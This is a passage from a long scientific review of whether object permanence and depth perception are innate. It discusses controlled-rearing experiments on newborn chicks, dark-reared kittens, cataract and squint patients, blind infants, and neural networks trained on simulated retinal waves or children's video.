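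This experiment is similar to the drawbridge experiment with babies. It also tests Piaget's idea that knowledge of objects comes from handling them. Some chicks had never been able to touch or peck their object, and they chose just as well as the others. But their earlier practice did include seeing the object go behind screens. The experiment therefore shows that chicks need very little experience of seeing objects hidden, but not whether they need any.

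### Automating the chick's world

Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues removed that experience by having computers run the whole experiment. Their chicks hatch in darkness, and experimenters wearing night-vision goggles carry them to white plastic chambers. Each chamber is 66 cm long and 42 cm wide, with a monitor on each of two opposite walls. The chicks see objects only on the monitors. Food and water are in transparent troughs, and the food is grain because a heap of grain, unlike an object, doesn't keep a fixed shape. A ceiling camera records the chick's position day and night.

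Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) used this method in four experiments, reported in *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*. The chicks developed object permanence within their first few days, even when they had never seen one object hide another.

The method produces a lot of data from very few animals. Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019) used it in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability* to check another laboratory's claim that newborn chicks learn the order in which shapes appear. The original researchers had collected six minutes of test data from each chick. The automated chambers collected 5,600 minutes per chick in the first experiment, and none of the 12 chicks showed any sign of this learning. Results from hand-run chick experiments evidently do not always replicate, so it matters that the automated studies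 of object permanence agree with the earlier ones.

### Chicks that had never seen hiding

Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) went further in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* by raising some chicks in a world where object permanence was false.

Their first experiment tested eight chicks in a world without hiding. For four days each chick watched a red object with three lobes move around an otherwise empty virtual room. Every two hours, the object switched to the monitor on the opposite wall. From the fifth day to the tenth, the chick could start a test by walking up to the object. Two striped blue screens then rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of it, and one of two things happened:

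- In an object movement trial, the object turned towards one of the screens and moved behind it.
- In an invisible displacement trial, one of the screens slid to the middle, covered the object, paused for three seconds and slid back, taking the hidden object with it.

Nothing more happened for two minutes, while the camera tracked how long the chick stayed near each screen. Invisible displacement, which belongs to the last of Piaget's six stages, is supposed to be harder because the chick never sees the object travel to its final place.

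The chicks spent more time near the correct screen in both kinds of trial. The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) for this experiment and the next. Here, *d* is the chicks' average preference for a screen, measured from an even split, divided by how much that preference varied among the chicks. The last column gives the number of chicks that individually showed a reliable preference in the first minute.

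| What the chicks grew up with | Test | Effect size, both minutes | Effect size, first minute | Chicks with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | Object moves | 2.31 | 2.93 | 8 of 8 |
| No hiding | Screen moves | 1.45 | 1.37 | 7 of 8 |
| Natural hiding | Object moves | 2.29 | 5.59 | 4 of 4 |
| Teleporting | Object moves | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4 of 4 |

These effect sizes are far above 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, but they partly reflect how precisely the cameras measured each chick. Suppose chicks spend 63 per cent of their time near one of two monitors, 13 points more than chance. If their scores have a standard deviation of 35 points, as in the hand-run study of shape order, the effect size is about 0.37. With a standard deviation of 10 points, typical of the automated chambers, the same preference gives an effect size of 1.3. So an effect size of 2 here doesn't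 mean that chicks understand hidden objects better than babies whose looking times give a smaller one.

The preference was strong at first, declined gradually and was weak by the second minute. The chicks may have forgotten, or they may have reacted sensibly to standing beside a screen for a minute without the companion coming out. In an earlier experiment with a real ball, chicks that had to wait before searching still chose correctly after delays of up to about three minutes, which makes simple forgetting less likely.

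The invisible displacement result does not show that chicks knew the object had moved, because a chick could choose correctly by going to whichever screen had just moved. That rule would not help in the object movement trials, where the screens stayed still once they had risen, but there the chick could go to where it last saw the object.

The claim that these chicks had no relevant experience is also open to doubt. They never saw one object go behind another, but they must often have turned away from their companion to eat and found it still there when they turned back. If a chick can learn from this that things persist while it isn't looking, it may be able to apply that to objects hidden behind screens. Because the computer tracks the chick, an experimenter could try to block this source of learning by moving the companion whenever the chick faces the other way.

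Another difficulty is that each chick completed an average of 1,351 trials, so the overall scores show little about how it responded the first time an object was hidden. The chicks that Regolin and colleagues tested succeeded on the first trial, but nobody had controlled what they saw beforehand. Together, the two kinds of study are good evidence that chicks need no practice with hidden objects, though neither is conclusive alone.

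### Chicks that saw objects teleport

The second experiment used eight new chicks. For four days, each watched its object move behind one of two grey screens, which sank into the floor 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds later. Four chicks lived in a natural world, where the object was always behind the screen it had gone behind. The other four lived in an unnatural world, where the object was always behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported.

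Both worlds were perfectly predictable, and a chick in the teleporting world never saw an object stay where it had gone. The events came in one-minute videos. If each video showed one event and the videos played around the clock, four days would have included about 5,760 events. A chick would have slept through many of them, but it would still have seen teleporting far more often than a baby in a laboratory sees any trick with a screen.

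The screens stayed up during the test, so the chicks got no further evidence either way. If the unnatural-world chicks had learned how their world worked, they should have waited by the screen that the object had not gone behind. All four preferred the screen it had gone behind, as the natural-world chicks did. Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks' object permanence develops before hatching and persists despite contrary evidence.

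The average chick completed 1,661 trials, so there's little doubt about what these eight chicks did, but the groups are too small to show how typical they are. Four chicks are enough to show that teleporting does not generally reverse the preference, but far too few to show that it has no effect. In the first minute, the effect size was 5.59 for natural-world chicks and 2.48 for unnatural-world chicks. That gap could easily be due to chance differences between the chicks in each group, but it could also mean that teleporting weakened the expectation somewhat. Wood and colleagues released the study as a preprint, and neither a journal version nor a repeat of the teleporting experiment seems to have appeared since.

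A more serious problem is that newborn chicks may be bad at learning this kind of rule, whether or not it conflicts with object permanence. In the study of shape order, chicks spent their first week watching sequences in which, for example, a cross always followed a triangle. They then showed no preference between the familiar order and a new one, spending 49.4 per cent of their time near the familiar one. They did recognise the shapes themselves, spending 65 per cent of their time near familiar ones. A chick that can't learn that a cross follows a triangle might also fail to learn that an object that goes in on the right will come out on the left.

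The natural-world chicks do not settle this, because they could pass the test without learning anything, by going to where the object disappeared. A better control would be a group raised with an arbitrary but physically possible rule, such as the object always going behind the striped screen. If chicks learned that rule but not the teleporting one, the case for a special resistance would be much stronger.

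The chicks also had little reason to change their behavior in this unnatural world. A chick that waited at the wrong screen saw its companion object again about 20 seconds later, a few steps away. It might even have learned where the object would reappear and still have been drawn to where it had vanished, much as some babies look at the right hiding place while reaching for the wrong one.

Measuring looking time instead of walking could help here. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues timed how long eight-day-old chicks looked when a screen came down to reveal either an object or an empty space. The chicks looked longer when an object had unexpectedly disappeared, but not when one had unexpectedly appeared. Researchers could show the same events to chicks from a teleporting world. If those chicks looked longer when the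 object stayed where it had gone, they would have learned the rule without acting on it.

### Why visible jumps matter

Some experience does change what chicks expect. When Prasad and colleagues raised chicks with an object whose visible path had jumps, the chicks did not develop object permanence. Wood and colleagues therefore distinguish visible jumps, which impair object permanence, from jumps behind a screen, which do not seem to. Even in the teleporting world, the object moved smoothly whenever it was in view.

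This fits poorly with their statement that object permanence develops before hatching. The chicks they tested had already watched an object for four days, and all of them had seen plenty of smooth motion. If chicks need that experience, then what they have at hatching is at most an unfinished ability that ordinary vision completes. Chicks would not have to learn object permanence from watching things hide, but they would still depend on seeing how objects normally move. (Experiments on mammals raised in the dark raise the same issue for depth perception.)

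Raising chicks with jumping objects may not damage object permanence specifically. Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, found that rearing with non-smooth motion also impairs chicks' ability to recognise objects. A chick that has trouble recognising its companion may have little reason to search for it, and so fail the hiding test. To check, researchers could compare chicks raised with and without jumps that approach the visible object equally well. If the ones raised with jumps still search at random when it is hidden, the damage goes beyond recognition.

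### A bias in the learning circuits

Wood and colleagues call object permanence an inductive bias. They point out that the chicks expected a hidden object to stay put even though they had never seen one do so, and that the chicks failed to learn about events that violate object permanence. The term "inductive bias" describes this behaviour well enough, but it doesn't explain what in the brain produces the bias.

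The circuits that learn from vision may be built to favour continuity. Wood and colleagues mention a learning rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, found in both birds and mammals. In its usual form, a connection between two neurons gets stronger when the first fires just before the second, and weaker when the order is reversed. An object that moves smoothly across the view activates neurons for neighbouring places one after another, so the rule links those neurons. The rule works over tens of milliseconds, so it can't link the neurons activated by an object that vanishes on one side and reappears on the other many seconds later.

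This would explain why teleporting is hard to learn. It does not explain how a chick remembers for a minute where its companion is. A minute is far longer than the rule's time window, so the chick would need some way of keeping the memory active, as in Munakata's model of infants' searching.

### Training before hatching

Wood and colleagues suggest that this learning rule could start operating inside the egg. The retinal waves that occur before hatching are somewhat like objects, because each is a connected patch with an edge that travels along an unbroken path. If the developing brain applies the rule to thousands of these patches, then before the chick has seen anything, its brain could come to expect things to move continuously. Wood and colleagues speculate that a critical period, after which certain connections become hard to change, might then lock in the expectation.

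*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested part of this idea with neural networks. The researchers generated 160,000 video frames with a simulator set to match recordings of chicks' retinal waves. They chose transformers because, unlike convolutional networks, transformers have no built-in small local filters. They trained the networks to give similar internal codes to frames from the same 300-millisecond window and different codes to frames further apart in time. The training data included no labels or pictures of real things.

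The researchers then froze the networks and tested them on lines and objects. Before training, the networks grouped objects by colour. After training, their later layers grouped objects more by shape, and their early layers responded to lines in an orderly way according to tilt. Units in later layers also came to respond to larger areas of the image than units in early layers, as happens in animals' visual systems. More wave frames generally made these effects stronger.

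Albert and colleagues' simulated waves produced edge detectors, and this result shows that waves could also prepare a visual system to notice whole shapes. Pandey and colleagues go too far when they present it as evidence that genes need not direct how the visual system is organised, because an animal's genes help to build the retina that makes the waves.

The larger gap is between shapes and hidden objects. None of the three tests required the networks to keep track of something out of sight, and retinal waves seem poorly suited to training this ability. A wave spreads and dies out, and the next one starts somewhere else. Waves don't pass behind one another and reappear on the other side. A brain could plausibly learn from them that things move smoothly while visible, but if it learned anything about what happens afterwards, one might expect it to learn that things stop existing.

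### An unlearned tracking routine

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain works, has suggested that the chicks' behaviour may involve no learning at all. He points to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that birds have in the form of the optic tectum. It contains a map of the visual scene and helps to turn an animal's eyes, head and body towards anything important. Byrnes thinks that it might also keep a running estimate of where important things are. The routine would work roughly like this:

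1. Each place on the map has a score for how likely it is that something worth approaching is there.
2. New visual information raises or lowers the scores.
3. When part of the scene moves across the view, the scores for that part move with it.
4. The chick heads for the place with the highest score.

When the companion goes behind a screen, the score stays high around the place where it vanished. Past outcomes don't change the routine, so a chick could watch thousands of objects teleport and keep going to the wrong screen. If the score faded without fresh evidence, that would also explain why the chicks' preference declines over two minutes. The routine handles invisible displacement too, since the high score would move with the sliding screen.

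Byrnes offers this as a hunch. He could not confirm that the superior colliculus can shift its map as the routine requires, and a chick that walks around for a minute would need a lot of shifting. But the proposal would explain the teleporting result without assuming that the chick tried to learn and could not.

Byrnes's routine has more trouble explaining how chicks choose between the screens that Chiandetti and Vallortigara used. A chick can't tell from a map of where important things might be that a ball won't fit under a flat screen. To choose correctly, the chick has to combine the object's size with the screen's shape, and the routine would need an extra step to do that. Either the choice depends on other parts of the brain, or the chick's idea of a hidden object includes more than a score on a map.

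The failure of chicks raised with jumping objects may not be evidence against an unlearned routine. The routine depends on the chick first learning, by imprinting, which object to approach. If jumps interfere with recognizing that object, the routine could be intact but have no object to track.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, and all of them could be true of a chick's brain, but they suggest different results for some experiments. The predictions in this table are less definite than they appear.

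| Experiment | Bias in learning circuits | Training by retinal waves | Midbrain routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the waves before hatching so that they jump | Little effect | Object permanence impaired | Little effect |
| Give far more teleporting, with a real cost for waiting at the wrong screen | Chicks gradually adapt | Chicks adapt unless a critical period has ended | The routine does not adapt |
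| Silence the visual areas of the forebrain | Object permanence lost | Object permanence lost | Object permanence survives |

Altering the waves would be the most direct test of prenatal training, but the waves also help to wire the midbrain's map, so a chick might fail because it could no longer locate things. It would have to pass other tests of vision first. In the teleporting experiment, a chick might learn to override a midbrain routine with some other part of its brain. Silencing the forebrain might impair the chick's memory of what its companion looks like.

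A simpler experiment would need only the existing chambers. The companion would go behind a stationary screen, and a second screen would then slide across in front of the first and continue to the far side. If the chick represents an object in a definite place, it should wait by the first screen. If it instead uses a routine that moves its scores along with whatever is moving in view, it would follow the second.

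Researchers could also train a network only on simulated waves and then test it on hidden objects. If the network passed, that would show that waves can be enough for object permanence, at least for that kind of learner. If it failed, that would suggest that brains need something besides the waves.

### From chicks to babies

Most of the rearing evidence comes from one task, in which a chick chooses between two screens, and results from this task may exaggerate how general the ability is. Chicks that can find a hidden companion may still search at random for a hidden worm. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chicken cognition, adds that chicks are not so good at predicting where a ball they have imprinted on will stop, based on the direction it was moving before it disappeared. A chick may be well prepared to keep track of its mother but much less prepared to track hidden objects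 in general.

Chicks benefit from having object permanence early because they follow a hen on foot within a day or two of hatching, and a chick that forgot her whenever she went behind a bush would soon get lost. Human newborns are carried, so they could manage without object permanence for months, and selection for having it at birth may have been weaker.

However, bird and mammal brains process sensory input with related circuits, according to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. These circuits have similar cell types, connections and gene activity, although birds arrange the cells in clusters and mammals arrange them in layers. Both groups also have retinal waves and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Human babies might well acquire object permanence the same way chicks do if it comes from these shared features, but the chick results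 reveal little about babies if it comes from a routine that evolved to help young birds follow their mothers.

A reviewer of the experiments by Szabó and colleagues doubted that comparing chick and human development makes sense at all, because similar behaviour could come from mechanisms that evolved separately. Wood and colleagues also leave open how far their result applies to animals that mature more slowly. The chick results do refute one general argument, that object permanence must be learned from watching things hide because a brain has no other way to acquire it. That makes an unlearned basis in babies more plausible, but babies could still acquire the ability in a different, slower way.

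Crows and their relatives would be a useful comparison because they hatch helpless and take weeks to leave the nest. *Development of cognition in corvids* describes how researchers already test them with hiding tasks designed for human infants and based on Piaget's stages. But a young crow needs feeding many times a day, which makes it much harder than a chick to raise alone in a box with two monitors.

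## Animals and people deprived of early vision

The chicks in the automated chambers always had something to look at. Researchers studying depth perception have raised other animals with no vision at all, or with only one working eye, and tested them once they could see normally. The closest human comparison is with children who are born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, and do not have surgery until years later.

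### Raised in the dark

Gibson and Walk also raised rats and kittens in the dark and then put them on the visual cliff. The rats avoided the deep side the first time they saw it in the light. But according to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, kittens that had spent their first 27 days in the dark crawled or fell onto the deep side as often as the shallow one. Kittens normally freeze when an experimenter puts them on the deep side, but these didn't. After a week in the light, they behaved like other kittens.

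The rats' behaviour shows that rats don't need visual experience to see a drop and avoid it. (Rats that could feel the glass with their whiskers would walk across the deep side, so the experimenters had to raise the central board to put the glass out of reach.) Kittens that have just come out of the dark can hardly see anything, so their behaviour doesn't show that kittens have to learn to see depth, or that they can learn it in a week.

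MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, raised kittens in the dark for six weeks, then tested them on a jumping stand, where a kitten must step down from a platform onto a closed door rather than the open one beside it. For the first day or two the kittens seemed blind and felt for the closed door with their paws. On average they took three days to find it by sight, perhaps from its brightness alone, and five and a half days to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. After a month in the light, the finest stripes they could see were still about four times as wide as the finest that normal kittens of their age can see, but they caught up after about three months.

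Gibson and Walk's kittens had spent less time in the dark, but they may have failed on the cliff because they could not make out the pattern on either side. They recovered in a week, about as long as MacNeill's kittens needed to see stripes. Yet within a day of first seeing light, the dark-reared kittens followed a swinging ball with their heads and struck at it, so some parts of vision depend on experience much more than others.

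Mitchell and Maurer (2022) report in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* that darkness also slows the schedule on which a cat's visual cortex becomes sensitive to experience and then loses that sensitivity. A six-week-old kitten raised in the dark may therefore have a less mature brain than other kittens its age, as well as less visual experience.

### The carried kittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the effect of seeing from the effect of moving. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around, and a mechanism linked to it carried the other along a similar path. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. On the visual cliff, the active kittens could tell the deep side from the shallow side, while the carried kittens showed no sign of doing so.

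According to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), Held thought that an animal learns to use vision by matching its movements with the changes they produce in what it sees. When a kitten takes a step, nearby things shift in its view in a predictable way. A carried kitten sees the shift but has made no movement to match it with. Held found something similar in adults who wore prisms that displaced their view to one side. They learned to correct for the prisms if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they controlled it themselves.

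Held's group also tested whether the carried kittens might just have been timid, or unused to moving in response to what they saw. In this experiment, each kitten moved itself while one eye was open and rode passively while the other was open. It passed the cliff test and stretched out its paws to meet an approaching surface when using the first eye, but failed both tests when using the second, which rules out general timidity.

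But the result has been hard to replicate, and walking may not be what matters. Another team suspected that carried kittens paid less attention to their surroundings. It gave some carried kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the two sides of the cliff apart, while carried kittens with similar time in the light but nothing to hold their attention could not. This could also explain the one-eye results, if a kitten paid less attention whenever it was carried. Kittens apparently do not need to walk, though some control over what they see may still help them.

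*Where Is the Action in Perception?* notes that the carried kittens may have seen exactly what the active kittens saw, but not yet learned how to use it to guide their movements. The cliff test and the paw test cannot rule this out, because both require a kitten to act on what it sees. A test that required no action, like Campos's heart-rate measurements with babies, would have been more informative.

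Human babies are carried for months, yet those who can't crawl still put out their hands to meet the shallow side of the visual cliff. If carried kittens don't develop this response, babies must get the necessary experience some other way, perhaps by turning their heads or reaching for things. The kitten experiment is therefore decent evidence that experience helps animals act on depth, though it is weak evidence that babies must move around on their own before they can see depth.

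### Covering or misaligning one eye

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex of cats. In normal cats, 84 per cent of the cells responded to either eye. The researchers then sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for a period early in life. When they opened the eye, very few cells responded to it. Closing one eye of an adult cat for three months had no such effect.

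Closing both eyes did less harm than closing one. The cells behaved abnormally, but they responded far more than cells do to an eye that has been closed while the other stayed open. Disuse alone therefore could not explain why cells stop responding to a single closed eye, because it would have done at least as much harm when both eyes were closed. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for connections to each cell, and that an eye that sends a clear picture displaces one that does not.

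Hubel and Wiesel also misaligned the eyes of some kittens by cutting an eye muscle. Each eye still had a clear view, but the two views no longer matched, and most cells came to respond to only one eye. Such cells are of little use for measuring disparity. *Non-Invasive Recording of Ocular-Following Responses in Children* reviews evidence suggesting that stereopsis relies on cells with input from both eyes.

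A sensitive period, or critical period, is a stage of life when experience has an unusually strong effect on some part of the brain. Hubel and Wiesel thought that from about the fourth week of life to the end of the third month, kittens were vulnerable to having one eye closed. Later experiments found some effect at eight months or more, although Mitchell and Maurer point out that this finding rests on very few cats.

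Different aspects of vision have different sensitive periods. In one experiment, researchers let kittens see through only one eye while everything moved in one direction, then switched both the open eye and the direction. Most of the cells they recorded in the visual cortex ended up responding mainly to the eye that was open last, but preferring the direction the kittens saw first. The cells could therefore still change which eye they responded to after their preferred direction had become fixed.

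### Failing to learn and losing what was there

An animal that grows up without normal vision and cannot judge depth may never have had the chance to learn. Alternatively, it may have had the necessary circuits at birth, or developed them without visual experience, and then lost them through disuse. In the second case, experience maintains the ability but does not create it, as with the Hindi consonants that English-learning babies gradually stop telling apart.

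Hubel and Wiesel favoured the view that cells responding to both eyes are lost through "a deterioration of innate connections", as quoted in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023). The best support comes from the alternating bands of the visual cortex that serve the left and right eyes. Horton and Hocking found that these bands are already fully separate in newborn macaques, before the monkeys have seen anything. Yet closing one eye can still disrupt the bands until the monkey is 10 to 12 weeks old. The pattern therefore forms before the monkeys can see, though spontaneous waves of activity in the retina may help create it, and they need normal vision to keep it.

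(The same finding is a problem for the idea that human babies develop stereopsis at three or four months because these bands separate then. If humans are like macaques, the bands would be in place months earlier.)

Deprivation can also alter vision that has already matured. In cats, the way cortical cells combine signals from the two eyes matures by three or four weeks of age, but closing one eye can change it until at least ten months. Similarly, a dense cataract in one of a child's eyes can permanently reduce that eye's sharpness if it forms at any time in roughly the first ten years, although sharpness normally finishes developing well before then. A child who loses sharp vision at seven had already developed it, so a failure to learn can't explain the loss.

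Most deprivation experiments offer no clue about whether the animals lost an ability or never developed it, because nobody measured the ability before the deprivation began. The speed of recovery doesn't help much either. Kittens that pass the cliff test after a week in the light might have learned to see depth in that week, or their existing circuits might have needed a week to start working properly. Experiments that cover one eye are even harder to interpret, because they deprive that eye of vision and also give the other eye an advantage.

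Success after deprivation is more informative than failure. A rat raised in the dark that avoids a drop can't have learned to do so by looking at drops. But if a kitten raised in the dark falls off the edge, the cause could be a lack of chances to learn, lost neural connections, blurred vision or slower growth.

### Children with a squint

Like the kittens with misaligned eyes, some children have eyes that point in different directions, a condition called a squint. Stereopsis normally begins at around three months, so a squint may prevent it from developing if it starts before then, or destroy it if it starts later. Estimates of when this risk ends vary. Maimon and colleagues cite research that puts the end of the critical period for stereopsis at four to five years, and other research suggesting that the period for binocular vision in general tapers off at six to eight.

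Yagasaki, Yokoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Stereopsis outcome in refractive accommodative esotropia successfully aligned by full hypermetropic correction*, reviewed 171 patients with an inward squint caused by long-sightedness. Glasses had straightened all the patients' eyes, but 52 had no measurable stereopsis, 82 had coarse stereopsis, and only 37 could detect disparities of 60 seconds of arc or less. Even a threshold of 60 seconds is several times coarser than the best adult performance. The patients' stereopsis was related to the age at which the squint began, but not to how long the eyes had been misaligned.

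This kind of squint usually appears after a child's first birthday, when most children have had stereopsis for months, so many of the 52 patients probably had it and lost it. Some may have had subtler eye problems from early on and never developed it, but the overall pattern fits maintenance better than learning. It does not show whether a baby needs to see with both eyes for stereopsis to appear. To find out, researchers would need to test infants whose eyes had never worked together, very soon after treatment.

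The closest evidence comes from children who had surgery much later. Maimon and colleagues tested eight children in Ethiopia, four to six days after cataract surgery. Two boys, aged 11 and 13, had been blind in both eyes from birth, and a 14-year-old boy had been blind in one eye from birth. The other five children had lost the sight of one eye through injury only weeks before surgery. Each child looked along a string with three beads. People with normal binocular vision see the string as two strings that cross. None of the three boys born with cataracts showed binocular depth perception, whereas four of the five injured children did.

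The group is small, but the striking contrast suggests that a few weeks without the use of one eye does little harm to a child who has already had years of normal vision. However, the boy born blind in one eye could still only count fingers at one metre with it, and one of the others saw six times more sharply with one eye than with the other. That much imbalance could by itself interfere with binocular vision. A test in the first week also can't show whether the boys would have gained stereopsis later.

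### Matching touch to sight

In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by looking if he suddenly gained sight. John Locke discussed the question, and it became a test of Berkeley's view that touch teaches people to see.

Project Prakash finds children in India with curable blindness, treats them and studies how they learn to see. By 2013 it had operated on more than 400 children, according to *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*. Held, Pawan Sinha and their colleagues (2011) tested a version of Molyneux's question on some of these patients. According to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, five children aged 8 to 17 could tell objects apart by sight after treatment, but could not connect what they saw with objects they knew by touch. They learned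 to do so within days. The two boys in Ethiopia who had been blind from birth matched a shape they were feeling to one they could see in nine trials out of ten, but they were tested four or five days after surgery, so they had already had some practice.

The answer to Molyneux's question therefore seems to be no, at least at first. The philosopher John Schwenkler doubts that the experiment settles the question. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains his objection that the children may have matched one picture to another by simple features, such as the number of lines, without seeing the solid shapes at all. If so, they had no visual shape to compare with the one in their hands.

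The result is even weaker evidence about whether depth perception is innate. Someone could be born able to see depth and still need to learn how a seen cube corresponds to a felt one. Schwenkler (2015), in *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, endorses a related point, that nativists have to expect newly sighted people to immediately recognize by sight the shapes they know by touch only if they also think that sight and touch share a code from birth. The children may also have been born with a link between the two senses and lost it during years of blindness.

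### Illusions of depth and size

In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across two converging lines, and the bar nearer to where the lines meet looks longer. The usual explanation is that the brain treats the lines as a railway track going off into the distance, so it takes that bar to be farther away and therefore bigger. Some psychologists attribute the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line, to people's experience of the corners of rooms and buildings. If people learn these cues from years of looking, someone who has just gained sight should see the Ponzo bars as equal.

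Gandhi, Kalia and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, tested newly sighted children aged 8 to 16 and found that they saw both the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer illusions immediately after gaining sight. The brain may use perspective to judge size without having to learn how. Alternatively, the illusions may have little to do with depth and come from some simpler way the brain measures lines, in which case the result is not evidence about pictorial depth cues. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* (2023) gives the second explanation some support, because it found that children with poor vision from birth see that illusion more strongly than other children. If the illusion came from long experience of clearly seen corners, we would expect them to see it less strongly.

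Gandhi and colleagues concluded that size constancy is probably innate. Andres, McKyton and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Size constancy following long-term visual deprivation*. They studied 23 Ethiopian children who had had cataract surgery years after birth. Most could judge an object's real size reasonably well at different distances. They tended to overestimate the size of far objects, whereas sighted children usually underestimate it. Although doctors had diagnosed the children with complete cataracts in both eyes, they turned out to have had some sight at very close range before surgery. Zohary, whose laboratory ran the study, adds in *Recent Findings* that many of them could already judge size then. They may have learned to do so from experience, because even a very blurred object looks smaller as it moves away, and a child can check the size of anything within reach by touching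 it.

In studies of sight restoration, patients who seem to have been blind from birth may have had years of poor vision, so when they succeed at a task, we cannot be sure that they had no chance to learn it. Experiments with newborns are better evidence that size constancy needs little visual experience.

### Shading, overlap and hidden parts

Newly sighted children have much more trouble with other pictorial cues. McKyton, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2015), in *The Limits of Shape Recognition following Late Emergence from Blindness*, asked Ethiopian patients to find the odd item in a group. The patients soon learned to do this when the item differed in colour, size or outline. They generally could not when they had to infer its shape from shading or from how one shape partly covered another. They had improved little a year after surgery.

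Sighted babies begin to use pictorial cues at about five to seven months. The patients may therefore have missed a period in which people normally learn these cues, or they may have lost circuits that would otherwise have matured then. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* describes how people who had cataract surgery between 1 and 17 months of age did on a task with illusory contours, which are edges that people see where nothing is drawn. Deficits appeared in those who had been without normal vision for more than five or six months. This suggests that even a few months of early deprivation can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

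The patients also have difficulty grouping shapes. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Gestalt processing in late-sighted children and deep neural networks*, showed ten Project Prakash patients grids of shapes grouped by cues such as brightness, form and spacing, and asked whether the shapes formed rows or columns. The children did no better a month after surgery than before it, and the five tested again at about four months still did badly. Sighted babies respond to some of these cues by three months of age. However, the babies only had to look longer at a new pattern, which is easier than deciding whether a pattern forms rows or columns.

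Children who gain sight late can learn some tasks that involve hidden parts. In *Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness*, Orlov, Raveh and colleagues (2021) moved shapes behind a narrow slit, so that the children saw only a thin slice at a time. To recognise a shape, a child had to remember the slices that had gone out of sight and join them up, taking account of the shape's speed. The newly sighted children could judge the direction of motion as well as their sighted peers, but at first they could not recognise the shapes. With time and practice, they learned to recognise them as well as their peers did.

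This is clearer evidence of learning than most deprivation studies provide, because the children could not do the task at first and improved with experience. It also shows that a brain can learn late in childhood to keep track of the parts of an object that have become hidden. The children already knew from touch that objects continue to exist, so they were learning to apply that knowledge to vision. Motion may have helped them. The overlapping shapes that McKyton's patients failed to interpret did not move, and sighted babies also perceive a partly hidden object as whole months earlier when it moves.

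Seeing well early in life does not guarantee recovery after a long period of blindness. M.M., a man who lost his sight at three and regained it in his forties, had presumably learned to see solid shapes as a toddler. According to Huber (2015), he still had trouble with three-dimensional form, objects and faces more than a decade afterward. If he could perceive these at three, he lost the ability during four decades without vision. He may also have needed more than three years to develop it fully.

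### Hidden things for blind babies

A silent object is hidden from a baby born blind whenever she is not touching it. If babies have to learn that objects persist, she must learn it through touch and sound, because she cannot watch a ball roll behind a sofa.

The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg made the best-known observations of blind babies in the 1960s and 1970s, following ten babies in her main study. *A Systematic Review of the Literature on Parenting of Young Children* reports that blind babies do not reach towards objects in their first months. If someone takes a silent toy out of a blind baby's hands, the baby will sometimes make a brief movement after it. Between six and eight months, blind babies begin to retrieve a nearby object that has fallen. Fraiberg found that they usually did not reach for an object they could only hear until the last three months of their first year, several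 months after sighted babies start to reach for things they see.

That delay does not show that object permanence is delayed, or that babies need vision to learn that things exist when out of reach, because reaching for a sound is hard for other reasons. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, point out that hearing often gives only the general direction of an object, while vision locates it precisely. A blind baby also has to work out that the rattling she hears comes from the same thing she was holding a minute ago, whereas a sighted baby can see the rattle shake as she hears it. And since a baby who hears a sound has evidence that something is there now, reaching for it is not really a test of whether she thinks a silent thing still exists.

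The fallen toy is a better test, since the baby has no cue that it is still there. Blind babies pass it at six to eight months, slightly before sighted babies begin to lift a cloth to find a toy, but the two tasks are too different to show that blind babies are ahead. Piaget would have called passing the fallen-toy test an early stage, because the baby may only be continuing a movement she had already started. There are also few observations. The same review found 34 studies on how children with visual impairments explore, but only three that described in detail how exploration begins in the first months of life.

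Blind children come to understand that objects persist, so people don't need to see things disappear and come back to acquire object permanence. This agrees with the chick experiments, but it is weaker evidence for an innate ability, because a blind baby loses hold of things and finds them again many times a day and could learn from that.

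## Neural networks trained on what children and chicks see

Researchers can train a neural network again and again on different experiences to find out which ones matter, which they can't do with a baby's first year. They choose the network's starting structure, control all the data it receives and test it as often as they like. Several groups have trained networks on video from head cameras worn by young children, or on simulated views from inside a chick's rearing chamber.

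### What a trained network can prove

If a network starts with random connections, trains only on video from one child's life and learns to tell which of two things is nearer, then the video contains enough information for at least one kind of learner to acquire that ability. This is a learnability result. A single such success refutes, for that ability, the nativist argument that a baby's experience is too sparse and noisy to learn from.

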